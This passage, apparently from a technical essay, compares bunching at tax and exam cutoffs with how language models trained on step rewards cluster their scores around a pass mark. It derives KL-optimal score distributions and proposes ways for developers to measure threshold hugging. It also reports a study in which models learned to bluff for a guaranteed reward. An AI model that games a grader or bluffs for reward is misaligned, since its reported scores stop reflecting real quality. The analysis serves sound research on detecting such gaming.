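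The estimate of relabelling depends mostly on the drop in other expenses, so its closeness to the raw figure of a quarter does not independently confirm it. Relabelling may also not explain the whole drop. Some firms may have cut office costs to pay for research, or checked their accounts more carefully and found research costs they had previously missed. When Chen and colleagues re-estimated the model assuming that such causes explained a quarter of the drop, their main results hardly changed, though a much larger share would affect them more.

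Productivity is a separate check on whether reported R&D is real, because calling a manager's salary R&D should not make a firm more productive. Large firms above the threshold were about 4 percent more productive than those below it, partly because more productive firms were more likely to join the programme. Chen and colleagues account for this selection in their model and estimate that doubling real R&D raises productivity by 9 percent. They argue that the return to R&D in China looks low in other data because those data include relabelled costs.

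### Records kept by someone else

Employees in Pakistan report their own taxable income, but their employers also report their wages to the tax authority. An employee who reaches a notch by claiming a false deduction changes only the taxable income, while one who really earns less lowers both figures. Kleven and Waseem compared the bunching in the two distributions and concluded that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real.

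Treating employees' bunching as a real response relies on earlier evidence that people rarely evade tax on income that a third party reports. If an employer agreed to pay part of a salary in cash, evasion would look like a real response. The self-employed bunched more, but they have no employer to report their earnings, so their real responses can't be separated from evasion in this way.

Waseem (2013), in *Essays on Taxation in Limited Tax Capacity Environment*, describes two situations where misreporting is the most likely explanation for bunching even without a second record. In one, which he studied with four co-authors, Pakistani companies owe the larger of a tax on profits and a much lower-rate tax on turnover. If the rates are 30 percent of profits and 0.6 percent of turnover, the turnover tax applies to companies whose profits are below 2 percent of turnover. Above that point, a company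 saves 30 rupees in tax for every 100 rupees of invented costs, and below it the company saves nothing. The reward for real production changes much less, so bunching at 2 percent would mostly consist of companies that had exaggerated their costs. Waseem and his co-authors found large bunching at the actual kinks, and estimated that taxing turnover reduces evasion by up to 60 to 70 percent of corporate income.

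The other situation involves no cutoff. In June 2010, Pakistan announced a higher tax on partnerships and backdated it to a tax year that had nearly ended. The partners had already done most of the year's work, so they could change little except their tax returns. The number of partnerships reporting taxable earnings for that year still fell by 41 percent. Waseem found that about 55 percent of the owners of partnerships that disappeared later reported income as sole proprietors. Some may really have split up their businesses, while others may only have changed how they described them.

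### Marks raised by teachers

The person who marks an exam may have the best opportunity to change the mark. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) studies New York's Regents Examinations, which students must pass to graduate from high school. The exams are scored from 0 to 100, with important cutoffs at 55 and 65. Until 2012, teachers at the student's own school marked the exams, and the rules required a second marking of maths and science exams scoring 60 to 64.

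Dee and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the marks away from the cutoffs, as in a bunching study of incomes. They estimated that teachers had raised the marks on about 6 percent of all core exams taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010, and on 43.9 percent of those that would otherwise have fallen just short. The analysis included only first attempts, so resits could not have caused the break.

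Several facts suggest that the teachers, rather than the students, produced the surplus of marks at the cutoff. Only the markers had the chart that converted points into final marks, so a student could hardly aim for exactly 65. The shape of the surplus also followed the marking scheme. In maths and science, where a teacher could usually add just enough points, nearly all the surplus was exactly at the cutoff. In English, one extra essay point typically raised the final mark by four, and the surplus extended several marks above the cutoff. On tests for younger children, which the state marked centrally, the distribution of marks had no break at the cutoffs.

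The strongest evidence comes from two changes to the marking rules. In 2011, after newspapers reported the pattern, the state banned schools from re-marking exams that students had narrowly failed. In 2012, some schools joined a pilot scheme in which teachers from other schools marked the exams. The table shows the estimated percentage of scores just below the 65 cutoff that teachers raised.

| June exams | Pilot schools | Other schools |
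|---|---|---|
| 2010, re-marking allowed | 73.2 | 62.4 |
| 2011, re-marking banned | 17.2 | 13.0 |
| 2012, outside markers in pilot schools only | 0.4 | 12.3 |

By June 2013, all the schools used outside markers, and the break in scores at the pass mark had disappeared. Students still had every reason to want a pass, so their own efforts cannot explain why it disappeared.

The teachers corrected only mistakes that hurt the student, and stopped once the student had passed. The teachers might call this correcting mistakes, but Dee and colleagues regard it as manipulation. Dee and colleagues think many teachers simply wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. The teachers were not obviously acting for their own benefit, since in a randomised experiment, schools that could earn bonuses for good results raised 41.3 percent of near misses, compared with 44.2 percent in schools without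 bonuses.

In a comparison of students who scored near 65 with those who scored higher, before and after the reforms, a raised mark increased a student's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points. It also reduced the chance of completing the requirements for a more advanced diploma by 9.8 points.

Resits help explain the second effect. After the reforms, the share of students near the cutoff who passed at the first attempt fell by 27.2 percentage points, but the share who passed within two years fell by only 11.0. The share who reached at least 70 within two years rose by 9.6 points. Some students evidently learned more because they failed, and a raised mark would have removed their reason to keep studying. These estimates assume that, without the reforms, outcomes for students near the cutoff and above it would have changed in parallel. They also leave out any effect of the old practice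 on how schools taught or on what a diploma was worth to employers.

*The Long-term Consequences of Teacher Discretion in Grading of High-stakes Tests* (Diamond and Persson, 2016) found a similar heap above the grade cutoffs in Sweden's national maths tests. Diamond and Persson report that teachers favoured students who had "a bad test day". They also compared students whose marks were close enough to a cutoff for a teacher to raise them with students whose marks were just outside that range, and found that a higher grade led to more education and higher earnings. Dee and colleagues put the effect on education at an extra half a year to a year.

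If a teacher knows that a student usually does better than they did on one poor test, raising the mark may make it more accurate. We can't tell whether that happened from the heap alone. The students' later success doesn't settle it either, because a higher grade may create opportunities without improving a student's mathematics. Diamond and Persson suggest that it can also change how students see their own ability.

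### Choosing a second measure

Researchers studying Chinese firms, Pakistani wages and New York exams all found a second measure that the people responsible for the first had little reason or ability to distort, and checked whether it changed too. Which measure to use depends on the suspected response. To detect relabelling, a researcher can look for a shortfall in the category the relabelled items came from. To detect adjusted measurement, someone with no stake in the result can measure the same thing again, as an independent scorer could for a language model's answers.

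For improvement, the researcher needs something that real change would affect. Suppose a school introduces a pass mark and average marks rise by 4 points. The pupils also sit a second exam, with no pass mark and outside markers, and their average there rises by 1.6 points. If learning worth one point on the first exam normally adds 0.8 points on the second, the pupils have really gained 2 points, or half of the reported increase. In general, the real share of an increase R in the first measure is

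M / (ρR),

where M is the increase in the second measure and ρ is the amount by which it normally rises for each unit of real improvement.

The researcher has to estimate ρ where the cutoff gives nobody a reason to distort the first measure. If the second exam covers different topics, ρ may be close to zero, and finding no increase would be almost no evidence about learning. The second measure also mustn't respond to the reward itself. Graduation is unsuitable in New York because students must pass the exam to graduate. Productivity could be unsuitable in China if firms spent the tax savings on better machinery.

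Selection can also produce a jump in the second measure. People who reach a cutoff may have been different from the start, as the more productive Chinese firms were, so the jump doesn't prove that they improved. A change in the rules helps because researchers can then compare similar people with and without the incentive.

### When bunching reflects real effort

People who work harder to reach a standard and then stop may be doing what the rule was meant to encourage, even though the resulting bunching often looks like gaming. In Blinder and Rosen's example, donors gave exactly the minimum needed for a grant, which was more than they would have given without the grant.

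Effort can also rise without leaving a heap. Okamoto and Ozaki (2026), in *On Extrapolation of Treatment Effects in Multiple-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs*, model students who can win a scholarship by reaching a mark of C. Effort e raises the expected mark s(e) and also the student's later earnings, while luck moves the actual mark up or down. If b is the value of the scholarship to the student and f is the density of luck, the scholarship adds

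b · s′(e) · f(C − s(e))

to the benefit of a little more effort. This is largest for students who expect to finish close to the cutoff. If luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 marks, raising the expected mark from 60 to 61 increases the chance of reaching 60 by about 8 percentage points. Raising it from 75 to 76 increases the chance by less than 0.1 points.

As with the entrance exam in the last section, studying harder causes no break in the density, so a density test would not detect the extra effort. A researcher might detect it by comparing similar students who face different cutoffs and checking whether both their marks and their later earnings differ. If the scholarship depended on parental income instead, the cutoff would not affect how hard students worked.

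Performance just above a cutoff can be genuine and still be worse than it would have been without the cutoff. Suppose many pupils score just above a pass mark of 60. If the pass mark made weaker pupils work harder, there should be fewer marks below 60 than in a comparable year without one, and if it made stronger pupils relax, there should be fewer in the 70s and 80s. A second exam could confirm both groups' marks as genuine, so the researcher also needs the counterfactual distribution to tell whether the pass mark helped.

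In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a notch can increase research more cheaply than a tax credit on every yuan of R&D if relabelling is common, because the government can concentrate its audits on the firms that claim to qualify. The credit is cheaper if firms have little incentive to relabel. But a bigger reward for reaching the notch encourages more relabelling. With a threshold of 6 percent, lowering the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raises the relabelled share of R&D by almost 10 percentage points.

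## What a step reward does to a model's score distribution

Each pupil, firm or taxpayer responds to a cutoff separately, and a histogram adds up their responses. A language model is a single policy whose outputs vary by chance, so it is less obvious what corresponds to the taxpayer. One could treat each output as a taxpayer that can raise its score with effort. This model predicts a spike at the cutoff and a hole below it. The mathematics of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty predicts instead that outputs keep their scores and only their probabilities change.

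### The tax model applied to outputs

Suppose every output has a natural score x, the score it would have without the gate. Raising the score to s incurs a penalty of (k/2)(s − x)², where k sets how steeply the penalty rises, and a score of at least τ earns a reward of R.

An output that starts below τ can stay where it is at no cost or rise to exactly τ. Rising further would cost more and earn nothing extra. The move to τ is worthwhile if

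(k/2)(τ − x)² ≤ R, or equivalently τ − x ≤ √(2R/k).

The right-hand side is the reach of the reward. If R is 1 and k is 8, the reach is 0.5. Moving an output up to the cutoff from 0.2 below incurs a penalty of 0.16 and earns a reward of 1, so the output moves. From 0.6 below, the penalty would be 1.44, so the output stays where it is. The output exactly 0.5 below is the marginal buncher, for which the penalty equals the reward.

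Suppose natural scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff is 1. About 16 percent of outputs would pass anyway. In the most extreme form of threshold hugging, another 15 percent, which start between 0.5 and 1, all move to exactly 1 and leave that range empty. Nearly half of the passing outputs then score exactly 1, and the median passing score falls from 1.41 to about 1.02.

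The tax estimator works fairly well here. Dividing the spike by the density at the cutoff gives a reach of 0.62, which is too high because natural scores become more common further below the cutoff. A developer who can sample the reference policy could avoid this error by finding the stretch below τ that holds 15 percent of the reference scores. Doubling the reward would extend the true reach only to 0.71, since the reach grows with the square root of R.

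The costly-improvement model assumes that each answer has a natural score, the score it would have had without the reward. In ordinary training, an answer can't be matched to a version of itself without the reward. An answer that scores 6.9 earns nothing and becomes rarer, but it does not turn into an answer that scores 7.0. The costly-improvement model would suit a system that revises a single draft, checks the score after each change and stops once the draft passes.

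### The optimum under a KL penalty

The more usual account starts from the quantity that training with a KL penalty is meant to maximise. For one prompt, this is

J(π) = Σ π(y)r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where the sums run over all possible answers y. The first term is the average reward, and the second is the KL penalty.

Consider moving a little probability from one answer to another. The move raises J if the second answer has a higher value of r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)]. At the optimum no such move can help, so this expression must be equal for all answers. Solving for π gives

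π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward over β.

This policy is also the only optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof from the identity

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

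Any other policy therefore falls short by β times its KL divergence from π*.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work on control theory by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s, and says the language-model literature largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the same formula applies whether the reward comes from human preferences or from automatic checks of correctness.

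A step reward takes only two values, so the formula becomes very simple. Every failing answer's probability changes by the factor 1/Z, and every passing answer's by the factor exp(R/β)/Z. If p₀ is the reference policy's pass rate, then

Z = 1 − p₀ + p₀ · exp(R/β).

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) derives the same common factor for all correct answers. Because the factor depends only on which side of τ an answer falls, it applies directly to the density of scores. If f₀ is the reference density, the trained density is

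f(s) = f₀(s)/Z for s < τ, and f(s) = f₀(s) · exp(R/β)/Z for s ≥ τ.

Training with the step reward multiplies the odds of passing by exp(R/β). If the reference density is continuous at τ, the log density of the trained model's scores jumps by exactly R/β there. Training multiplies the density of all passing scores by the same constant, so the distribution among passing answers keeps its shape. For example, if answers that score 9.4 were a tenth as common as answers that score 7.1 before training, and both pass, the ratio is the same afterward.

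These results are derived for an idealised optimum, not measured on a trained model. They assume that training can reach any probability distribution and continues until no improvement remains. Under those assumptions, a step reward produces a break in the density but no threshold hugging: it neither creates a spike at τ nor empties any range of scores below it. If the reference scores already had a heap at exactly 7.0, perhaps because the scorer tends to give round numbers, that heap would remain and grow larger.

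The predicted jump is often very large. With a reward of 1 and the coefficient β = 0.1 from the first section, R/β is 10, so the density just above the cutoff would be about 22,000 times the density just below it. If the reference policy passed a prompt 16 percent of the time, the trained policy would fail it only about once in 4,000 tries.

### Equal pass rates with different margins

Two invented cases show why the pass rate and the break do not determine whether a policy's scores cluster near the cutoff. In both, the reference scores for one prompt follow a standard normal distribution and the cutoff is 1, as in the costly-improvement example.

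In case A, R/β is 3 and nothing else affects the reward. The density above the cutoff grows by a factor of exp(3)/Z, which is about 5, and the density below shrinks to a quarter. The pass rate rises from 16 to 79 percent. The median passing score stays at 1.41, which is 0.41 above the cutoff.

In case B, R/β is 8, but a competing cost of 2β per unit of score also enters the reward. A penalty on length could have roughly this effect if better answers tend to be longer. The reward is now R − 2βs for a passing answer and −2βs for a failing one, so the trained density is proportional to

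f₀(s) · exp(−2s) · exp(8 · [s ≥ 1]),

where the square bracket equals 1 for a passing score and 0 otherwise. Multiplying a standard normal density by exp(−2s) shifts the whole bell curve down by two units, to a mean of −2. Without the step reward, barely one answer in 700 would then pass. The step reward multiplies the passing part by exp(8), or about 3,000, and brings the pass rate back up to 80 percent. But the passing scores now come from the far tail of the shifted curve, where the density falls steeply, and their median is only 0.21 above the cutoff.

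| | Reference | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 16% | 79% | 80% |
| Median passing score minus τ | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Share of all outputs between τ and τ + 0.5 | 9% | 46% | 66% |
| Average failing score | −0.29 | −0.29 | −2.00 |
| Log jump at τ | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Only case B hugs the cutoff by the definition in the first section, though both trained policies put a large share of their outputs just above it, and someone who saw only their histograms might think both do. Case A's outputs are concentrated near the cutoff because the reference policy's passing answers were already there, and training made all passing answers more common.

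The size of the reward has no effect on the margin in either case. In case A, a larger R would push the pass rate towards 100 percent but leave the median margin at 0.41. In case B, the margin depends on the competing cost relative to β. If the cost were β per unit of score instead of 2β, the median margin would be 0.28. Weakening the KL penalty also moves scores closer to the cutoff, and halving β with R and the cost unchanged would shrink the median margin to 0.13.

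The failing scores also differ. In case B, failing answers score about 1.7 points lower on average than under the reference policy, because the same cost applies to them. At this optimum, answers to a prompt tend to either barely pass or fail badly. A real length penalty would be messier, since answers with the same score vary in length, but a cost that rises with quality on both sides of the cutoff should have a similar effect.

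### Several prompts in one histogram

A developer will usually plot scores from many prompts together, but each prompt has its own reference density and its own Z, because Z depends on how often the reference policy passed that prompt. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same point for two-valued rewards, and warns that a success rate averaged over all prompts generally does not estimate this per-prompt rate.

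Pooling scores across prompts leaves the log jump at τ unchanged, provided each prompt's reference density is continuous at τ and R and β are the same for every prompt. Just below τ, the pooled density is a weighted sum of the prompts' f₀(τ)/Z terms. Just above τ, every term in that sum is multiplied by exp(R/β), so the ratio of the two densities is exp(R/β), however much the prompts differ in difficulty.

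When prompts differ in difficulty, training changes the shape of the overall score distribution above the cutoff. In one example, half the prompts are easy, with a mean reference score of 1, and half are hard, with a mean of −1, again with a standard deviation of 1 and a cutoff of 1. If R/β is 3, training raises the pass rate from 50 to 95 percent on the easy prompts and from 2 to 32 percent on the hard ones. The hard prompts' share of all passing answers rises from about 4 to 25 percent, which changes the shape because their passing scores are closer to the cutoff. Both before and after training, their median margin is 0.28, compared with 0.67 on the easy prompts.

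As a result, the pooled median margin falls from 0.65 to 0.54, although the median has not changed on any single prompt. The drop comes from a change in the mix of prompts among the passing answers, but a reader could easily mistake it for mild threshold hugging. Comparing trained and reference scores within each prompt would remove this effect.

### When training standardises the rewards

The result that the jump equals R/β assumes that the training program uses the reward without rescaling it, but many programs rescale it first. For each group of answers to the same question, the standard form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method described in the first section, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

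If two answers in a group of eight pass, each passing answer gets a standardised reward, or advantage, of about 1.73, and each failing answer gets −0.58. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) shows that, with 0/1 rewards, all passing answers in a group share one coefficient in the update and all failing answers share another. An answer at 7.0 thus gets the same credit as one at 9.4, as under the plain step reward. But multiplying R by ten would not change the advantages, because the standard deviation would grow by the same factor.

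Subtracting the average has no effect on the optimum, since it lowers every answer's reward equally. Dividing by the standard deviation does have an effect. The gap between the advantages of a pass and a fail is 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate on that prompt. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the consequences by treating training as a series of rounds. In each round, the pass rate from the previous round sets the advantages, and the policy moves all the way to the new optimum. The log jump in the density of scores is then

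1 / (β√(p(1 − p) + ε)),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The jump is 2/β on a prompt that the previous policy passed half the time, about 3.3/β if it passed 10 or 90 percent of the time, and about 10/β at 1 or 99 percent.

So the jump changes from round to round. Suppose β is 1 and a prompt has the reference scores from case A, with a reference pass rate of 16 percent. The first round gives a log jump of 2.7 and a pass rate of 74 percent. That pass rate is closer to one half, so the next jump is smaller, and the pass rate falls to 65 percent, then 61, and settles at 59 with a jump of about 2.0. If the policy had already reached 96 percent on this prompt, its pass rate would instead rise to nearly 100 under the same formula. Mroueh proves that any resting point lies above the reference pass rate, but there can be several, and the starting point affects which one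 the policy approaches.

Dymetman describes GRPO as optimising the plain KL-penalised objective. This description gives the right shape for each prompt's score distribution, because GRPO still multiplies the probabilities of all passing answers by the same factor. But it gives the wrong size for the jump at the cutoff if the implementation divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The factor would then differ between prompts, and the density ratio at the cutoff in a pooled histogram would be a weighted average of these factors, so one could not recover R/β from it.

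Other objectives also make the jump depend on the prompt. Some developers reward a policy when at least one of k answers passes (pass@k). *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that, for a 0/1 reward, the optimum is again the reference policy times an exponential, but with an effective β that varies by prompt. If p is the optimal policy's pass rate, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises with p at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k−1). The log jump is this rate divided by β. Since p itself depends on the jump, the equation has to be solved numerically. With case A's reference scores and β = 1/3, rewarding a pass in any of four answers would give a log jump of 1.6 and a pass rate of 49 percent, compared with 3 and 79 percent when each answer earns its own reward. The jump is smaller because raising the pass rate adds little reward once at least one of the four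 answers is likely to pass.

### Training that stops short of the optimum

Mroueh's experiment suggests how far a real run can be from the optimum. He trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics questions, with β = 0.1. At that value, the log jump is at least about 20 whatever the pass rate, so the optimal policy would pass more than 99 percent of the time even on a question that the reference policy answered correctly once in a million tries. After the model had trained on every question once, its average success rate on test questions had risen from 21 to 37.5 percent. Success rates moved towards the predicted resting points and then stopped getting closer, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors. His analysis also leaves out clipping, which GRPO normally uses to limit how much one update can change the policy.

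Gradient methods don't necessarily raise all passing answers at the same pace. When they do, an unfinished run looks like an optimum with a larger β, where the jump is too small but the shape above the cutoff is intact. In a simple model with one adjustable number per answer and no KL penalty, each step raises a passing answer's number in proportion to that answer's current probability. If one passing answer is twice as common as another, its number rises twice as fast, and the ratio between their probabilities widens. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward itself drives policies onto a few outcomes even when others are about as good, and that a KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it. This concentration will gather scores near the cutoff if the most common passing answer scores 7.1, and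 move them away from it if that answer scores 9.4.

Measuring a policy partway through training can even give the wrong direction of change. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained language models to say whether a statement follows from a set of logical rules. One verdict earned a guaranteed reward even when it was wrong, so giving it in those cases amounted to bluffing. The honest verdict earned a larger reward, but only if a checker accepted the model's supporting work. In one experiment, bluffing initially earned about 5 percent more than honesty. In all four of its runs, the share of honest verdicts on new problems fell to between 6 and 48 percent, then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent by step 160. The supporting work had improved by then, so honesty had begun to earn more than bluffing. These rewards involved no cutoff on a graded score, but the results show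 that a policy's behavior at one point in training may be a poor guide to its final behavior.

Bottman and Oblomkov left out the division by the standard deviation, and they note that including it would shift the point at which training starts to favour honesty. For one of their models, that point would be where the two rewards were equal, although the checker accepted only 77 percent of the model's attempts. Standardising rewards can therefore change which behaviour training favours, as well as how strongly.

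### Training without a KL penalty

Dymetman notes that some recent work drops the KL penalty. The optimum is then no longer unique, because every policy that always passes gets the maximum reward, whether all its answers score exactly 7.0, all score 9.4, or their scores are spread out as under the reference policy. The score distribution therefore depends on the starting point, the learning method and when training stops. In GRPO, when all the answers in a group pass, their advantages are zero, so the reward from that group doesn't change the policy.

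In theory, a very weak penalty differs from no penalty. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the distribution produced by sampling from the reference policy and discarding every failing answer. In that limit, the margins above the cutoff are distributed as they are among the reference policy's passing answers.

### Limited capacity

A network may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols match, and about 35 percent of the reference policy's sequences pass. He trained a policy that chose each symbol based only on the one before it, so it could not check the last symbol against the first.

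When R/β was 5, this policy put 97 percent of its probability on the three sequences whose symbols are all the same. When R/β was 10, it put 97 percent on 000 alone. The filtered model would have given about 49 percent to the six passing sequences that had almost no probability under the trained policy. The restricted policy could have come much closer to the filtered model, but only by failing more often, and at a low β the reward for passing outweighs everything else.

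A policy with enough memory to represent the filtered model exactly also collapsed when R/β was large, because the early steps pushed it towards a single answer. It collapsed much less when training started from a policy already trained with a moderate penalty. This toy example has 27 possible answers. Language models are far more flexible, but their conditions for passing are also far more complicated.

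*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes part of the problem to the target distribution itself, which tends to be concentrated when the penalty is weak and all correct answers earn the same reward. This is consistent with the formula for the optimum. The step reward never raises the probability of a rare passing answer relative to a common one, so an answer that makes up 90 percent of the reference policy's passing probability also makes up 90 percent of the optimal policy's.

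This kind of collapse can produce a sharp spike in a histogram of one prompt's scores. The spike's location would depend on which answer the policy converged on, so a spike just above τ on one prompt would be weak evidence that the policy was responding to the cutoff. Spikes just above τ on most prompts would be much harder to explain by collapse.

### A scorer that makes random errors

So far the scorer has given each answer a fixed score. Suppose instead that it adds a fresh random error each time it reads an answer, as a judge model may when it samples its verdicts. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, an answer whose true score is s passes with probability Φ((s − τ)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Its average reward is R times this probability, and the optimal density of true scores becomes

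f(s) = f₀(s) · exp[(R/β) · Φ((s − τ)/σ)] / Z.

The step is now a smooth slope, so the break at τ disappears. Answers above the cutoff no longer earn equal rewards, because one that is just good enough fails half the time. With R/β at 3 and σ at 0.5, the reference policy's probability for an answer one unit above the cutoff is multiplied by about four times as much as its probability for an answer at the cutoff. For the standard normal reference, the median margin among answers whose true score passes grows from 0.41 to about 0.64.

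Random scoring errors give the policy an incentive to keep a margin above the cutoff instead of hugging it. A density test could therefore find no break even if the gate had strongly affected the policy. The logged scores would also be smooth, because each contains a fresh error.

If a judge instead makes the same error every time, a mediocre answer that it scores 7.2 always passes. The results for the idealised optimum, including the jump of R/β, then hold for the judge's scores, even where those scores are wrong. Among answers scored 7.2, the mix of good and mediocre ones would be the same as under the reference policy. Training would make both more common, but the judge's passing scores would be no more reliable.

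### How a policy differs from a population of taxpayers

A histogram of incomes contains one choice from each of many people, who differ in ability, elasticity and knowledge of the tax. A histogram of scores for one prompt contains many draws from a single policy with fixed parameters, so its spread comes from randomness in sampling, and there is no distribution of elasticities to average over. Variation between prompts is the nearest equivalent to variation between people.

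The two also differ in what makes it hard to respond to a cutoff. For a taxpayer, moving to the cutoff gets harder with distance, as it does for an output in the costly-improvement model. Under a KL penalty, distance in score doesn't matter, and the size of the penalty depends on how rare passing answers were under the reference policy. Raising the pass rate from 16 percent to 79 percent, as in case A, requires a KL divergence of about 0.98, while raising it from 1 percent to 79 percent would require 3.1.

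Two reference policies could both pass 16 percent of the time, with the first policy's failures all scoring 0.1 below the cutoff and the second's all scoring 5 below. In the costly-improvement model with a reach of 0.5, the first would pass every time after training and the second would not change. At the KL optimum, both would reach 79 percent. Real training may fall somewhere between the two, since it may involve an effect that the KL formula does not include. A near miss may share more of its wording and reasoning with a passing answer than a complete failure does, so learning to produce one could easily make a network better at the other.

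A tax notch draws people from a limited range next to the cutoff, but at the KL optimum every failing answer loses the same proportion of its probability. In case A, about 59 percent of the probability that moved above the cutoff came from answers with scores below zero, more than one unit from the cutoff. Because the range of affected scores has no far edge, there is no marginal buncher. Dividing the excess of 63 percentage points by the reference density at the cutoff would still give a response of 2.6 units of score, but that figure would not measure anything that happened.

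The friction correction also fails, because it needs a dominated region, and a gate that rewards reaching a score, like the bonus cutoffs in the second section, has none. In the costly-improvement model, the range just below τ does empty out, but its width depends on R and k. An analyst would therefore have to know the cost of improvement before attributing any scores found there to friction.

At the KL optimum, some answers remain just below the cutoff even without friction. In case A, the density there is a quarter of the reference density, so the formula from the Pakistani study would give a stuck share of 25 percent and scale up the response by a third, even though no outputs are stuck. Removing those answers would move the policy further from the reference, and the extra penalty would exceed the extra reward. In case B, the density just below the cutoff is only 0.4 percent of the reference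 density, so the same formula would give almost no friction, although that policy fails about as often as case A's. Unfinished training would also leave answers below the cutoff, and the formula does not distinguish these from the answers that remain at the optimum.

A developer chooses R and β, the quantities that determine the response, so the optimal log jump for a plain step reward is known before training starts. An economist, by contrast, has to estimate an elasticity. Measuring the actual jump would show how close the run came to the optimum, not uncover a hidden preference of the model.

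## Measuring threshold hugging in a trained model

A developer can look for threshold hugging in a model's scores much as an economist looks for bunching in tax returns, but with better data, because the developer can sample the reference policy, rescore any output, and retrain with a different cutoff. Each part of the procedure proposed in this section has a precedent in work on taxes, exams or machine learning, but the combination is untested.

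The main measurements are the jump in the log density of scores at the cutoff τ, the margin by which outputs pass, and the quality of the passing outputs according to an independent scorer.

### Recording the scores

The developer should log each output's score before the gate converts it into a reward, along with the prompt, the training step and the scorer version.

The log should also record scores before any filtering. Suppose a system makes up to four attempts, stops at the first answer that passes, and logs only the answer it returns. In the earlier example, where the reference policy's scores follow a standard normal distribution and the cutoff is 1, the logged scores would have a log jump of about 1.7 at the cutoff even without training, for the same reason that resits cause a break in exam marks.

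Another system might always sample four answers and log only the best. This doesn't create a break in the score distribution at the cutoff, but it raises the median margin by which passing answers clear the cutoff from 0.41 to 0.48, which could hide mild threshold hugging.

### Sampling the counterfactual

The developer should estimate the counterfactual distribution from the reference policy's outputs, using the same prompts, sampling settings and scorer as for the trained policy.

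This comparison guards against false alarms. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, studied classifiers that hand difficult cases to a human expert. The classifier gives each case a "reject score", and cases above a cutoff go to the human. The researchers ran Cattaneo and colleagues' density test on these scores in five datasets, at a range of cutoffs. They set each cutoff after training the classifier, so the scores could not have responded to it.

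The test still rejected continuity at most cutoffs in a dataset of galaxy images, where the scores peaked around a single value. In a synthetic dataset, where the scores peaked at −1 and 1, it rejected continuity at the three cutoffs that sent the fewest cases to the human. It found no significant break in a dataset of hateful and offensive messages. A sharp natural peak in the scores can evidently look like a response to a cutoff.

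A language model's scores could have a similar peak if the judge tends to give round numbers. Suppose the reference policy produces 60 outputs scoring from 6.9 to just below 7.0 and 300 scoring from 7.0 to just below 7.1, most of them exactly 7.0. The log of the ratio of the second count to the first is ln 5, or about 1.6, even though the reference policy has not responded to a gate. If training changes the counts to 20 and 2,000, the log ratio becomes 4.6. Subtracting the reference policy's 1.6 gives an estimate of 3.0 for the jump that training added.

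Subtraction works here because the peak stays at the same score. If the reference scores peaked at 6 and training raised every score by one point, the peak would move to 7, and the subtraction would not remove it. Retraining without the gate would help rule this out.

Threshold hugging is also visible in a plot of the logarithm of the ratio of trained to reference density against score. In case A, the earlier example of a plain step reward, the plot is flat at −1.4 below the cutoff and flat at 1.6 above it. In case B, where a competing cost also penalises high scores, the plot falls by 2 per unit of score on each side of the cutoff, where it jumps up by 8. The downward slope above the cutoff is the threshold hugging. If the reward instead rose steadily with the score, the optimal policy's plot would slope upward without a jump.

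### How many outputs the log jump needs

Suppose the developer draws 10,000 independent outputs from the trained policy and counts those within 0.1 of the cutoff on each side. In case A there would be about 63 just below and 1,150 just above. The estimated log jump is ln(1,150/63), or 2.9, and its standard error is

√(1/63 + 1/1,150) = 0.13.

The true jump is 3. The estimate is 0.1 too low because the reference density slopes downward and is about 10 percent lower in the upper bin than in the lower one. A sample of 10,000 outputs from the reference policy would have about 254 in the lower bin and 230 in the upper, a log ratio of −0.1. Subtracting this log ratio brings the estimate to 3.0 but raises the standard error to 0.16, because the reference counts also vary by chance. A larger reference sample would remove most of that extra error without further training.

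In case B, there would be about one output just below the cutoff and 2,270 just above. The break is obvious, but its size is almost impossible to estimate, because a single output below the cutoff is compatible with a log jump anywhere from about 6 to 11. More than a third of such samples would have no outputs there. The developer would need about 600,000 outputs to expect as many below the cutoff as in case A.

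Wider bins hold more outputs, but they also cover more of the slope. The next table compares two bin widths, with 10,000 outputs from each policy.

| | Case A, bins of 0.1 | Case A, bins of 0.5 | Case B, bins of 0.1 | Case B, bins of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs just below τ | 63 | 372 | 1 | 10 |
| Outputs just above τ | 1,150 | 4,580 | 2,270 | 6,630 |
| Log ratio | 2.9 | 2.5 | 7.7 | 6.5 |
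| After subtracting the reference | 3.0 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Standard error | 0.16 | 0.07 | unreliable | 0.32 |
| True log jump | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

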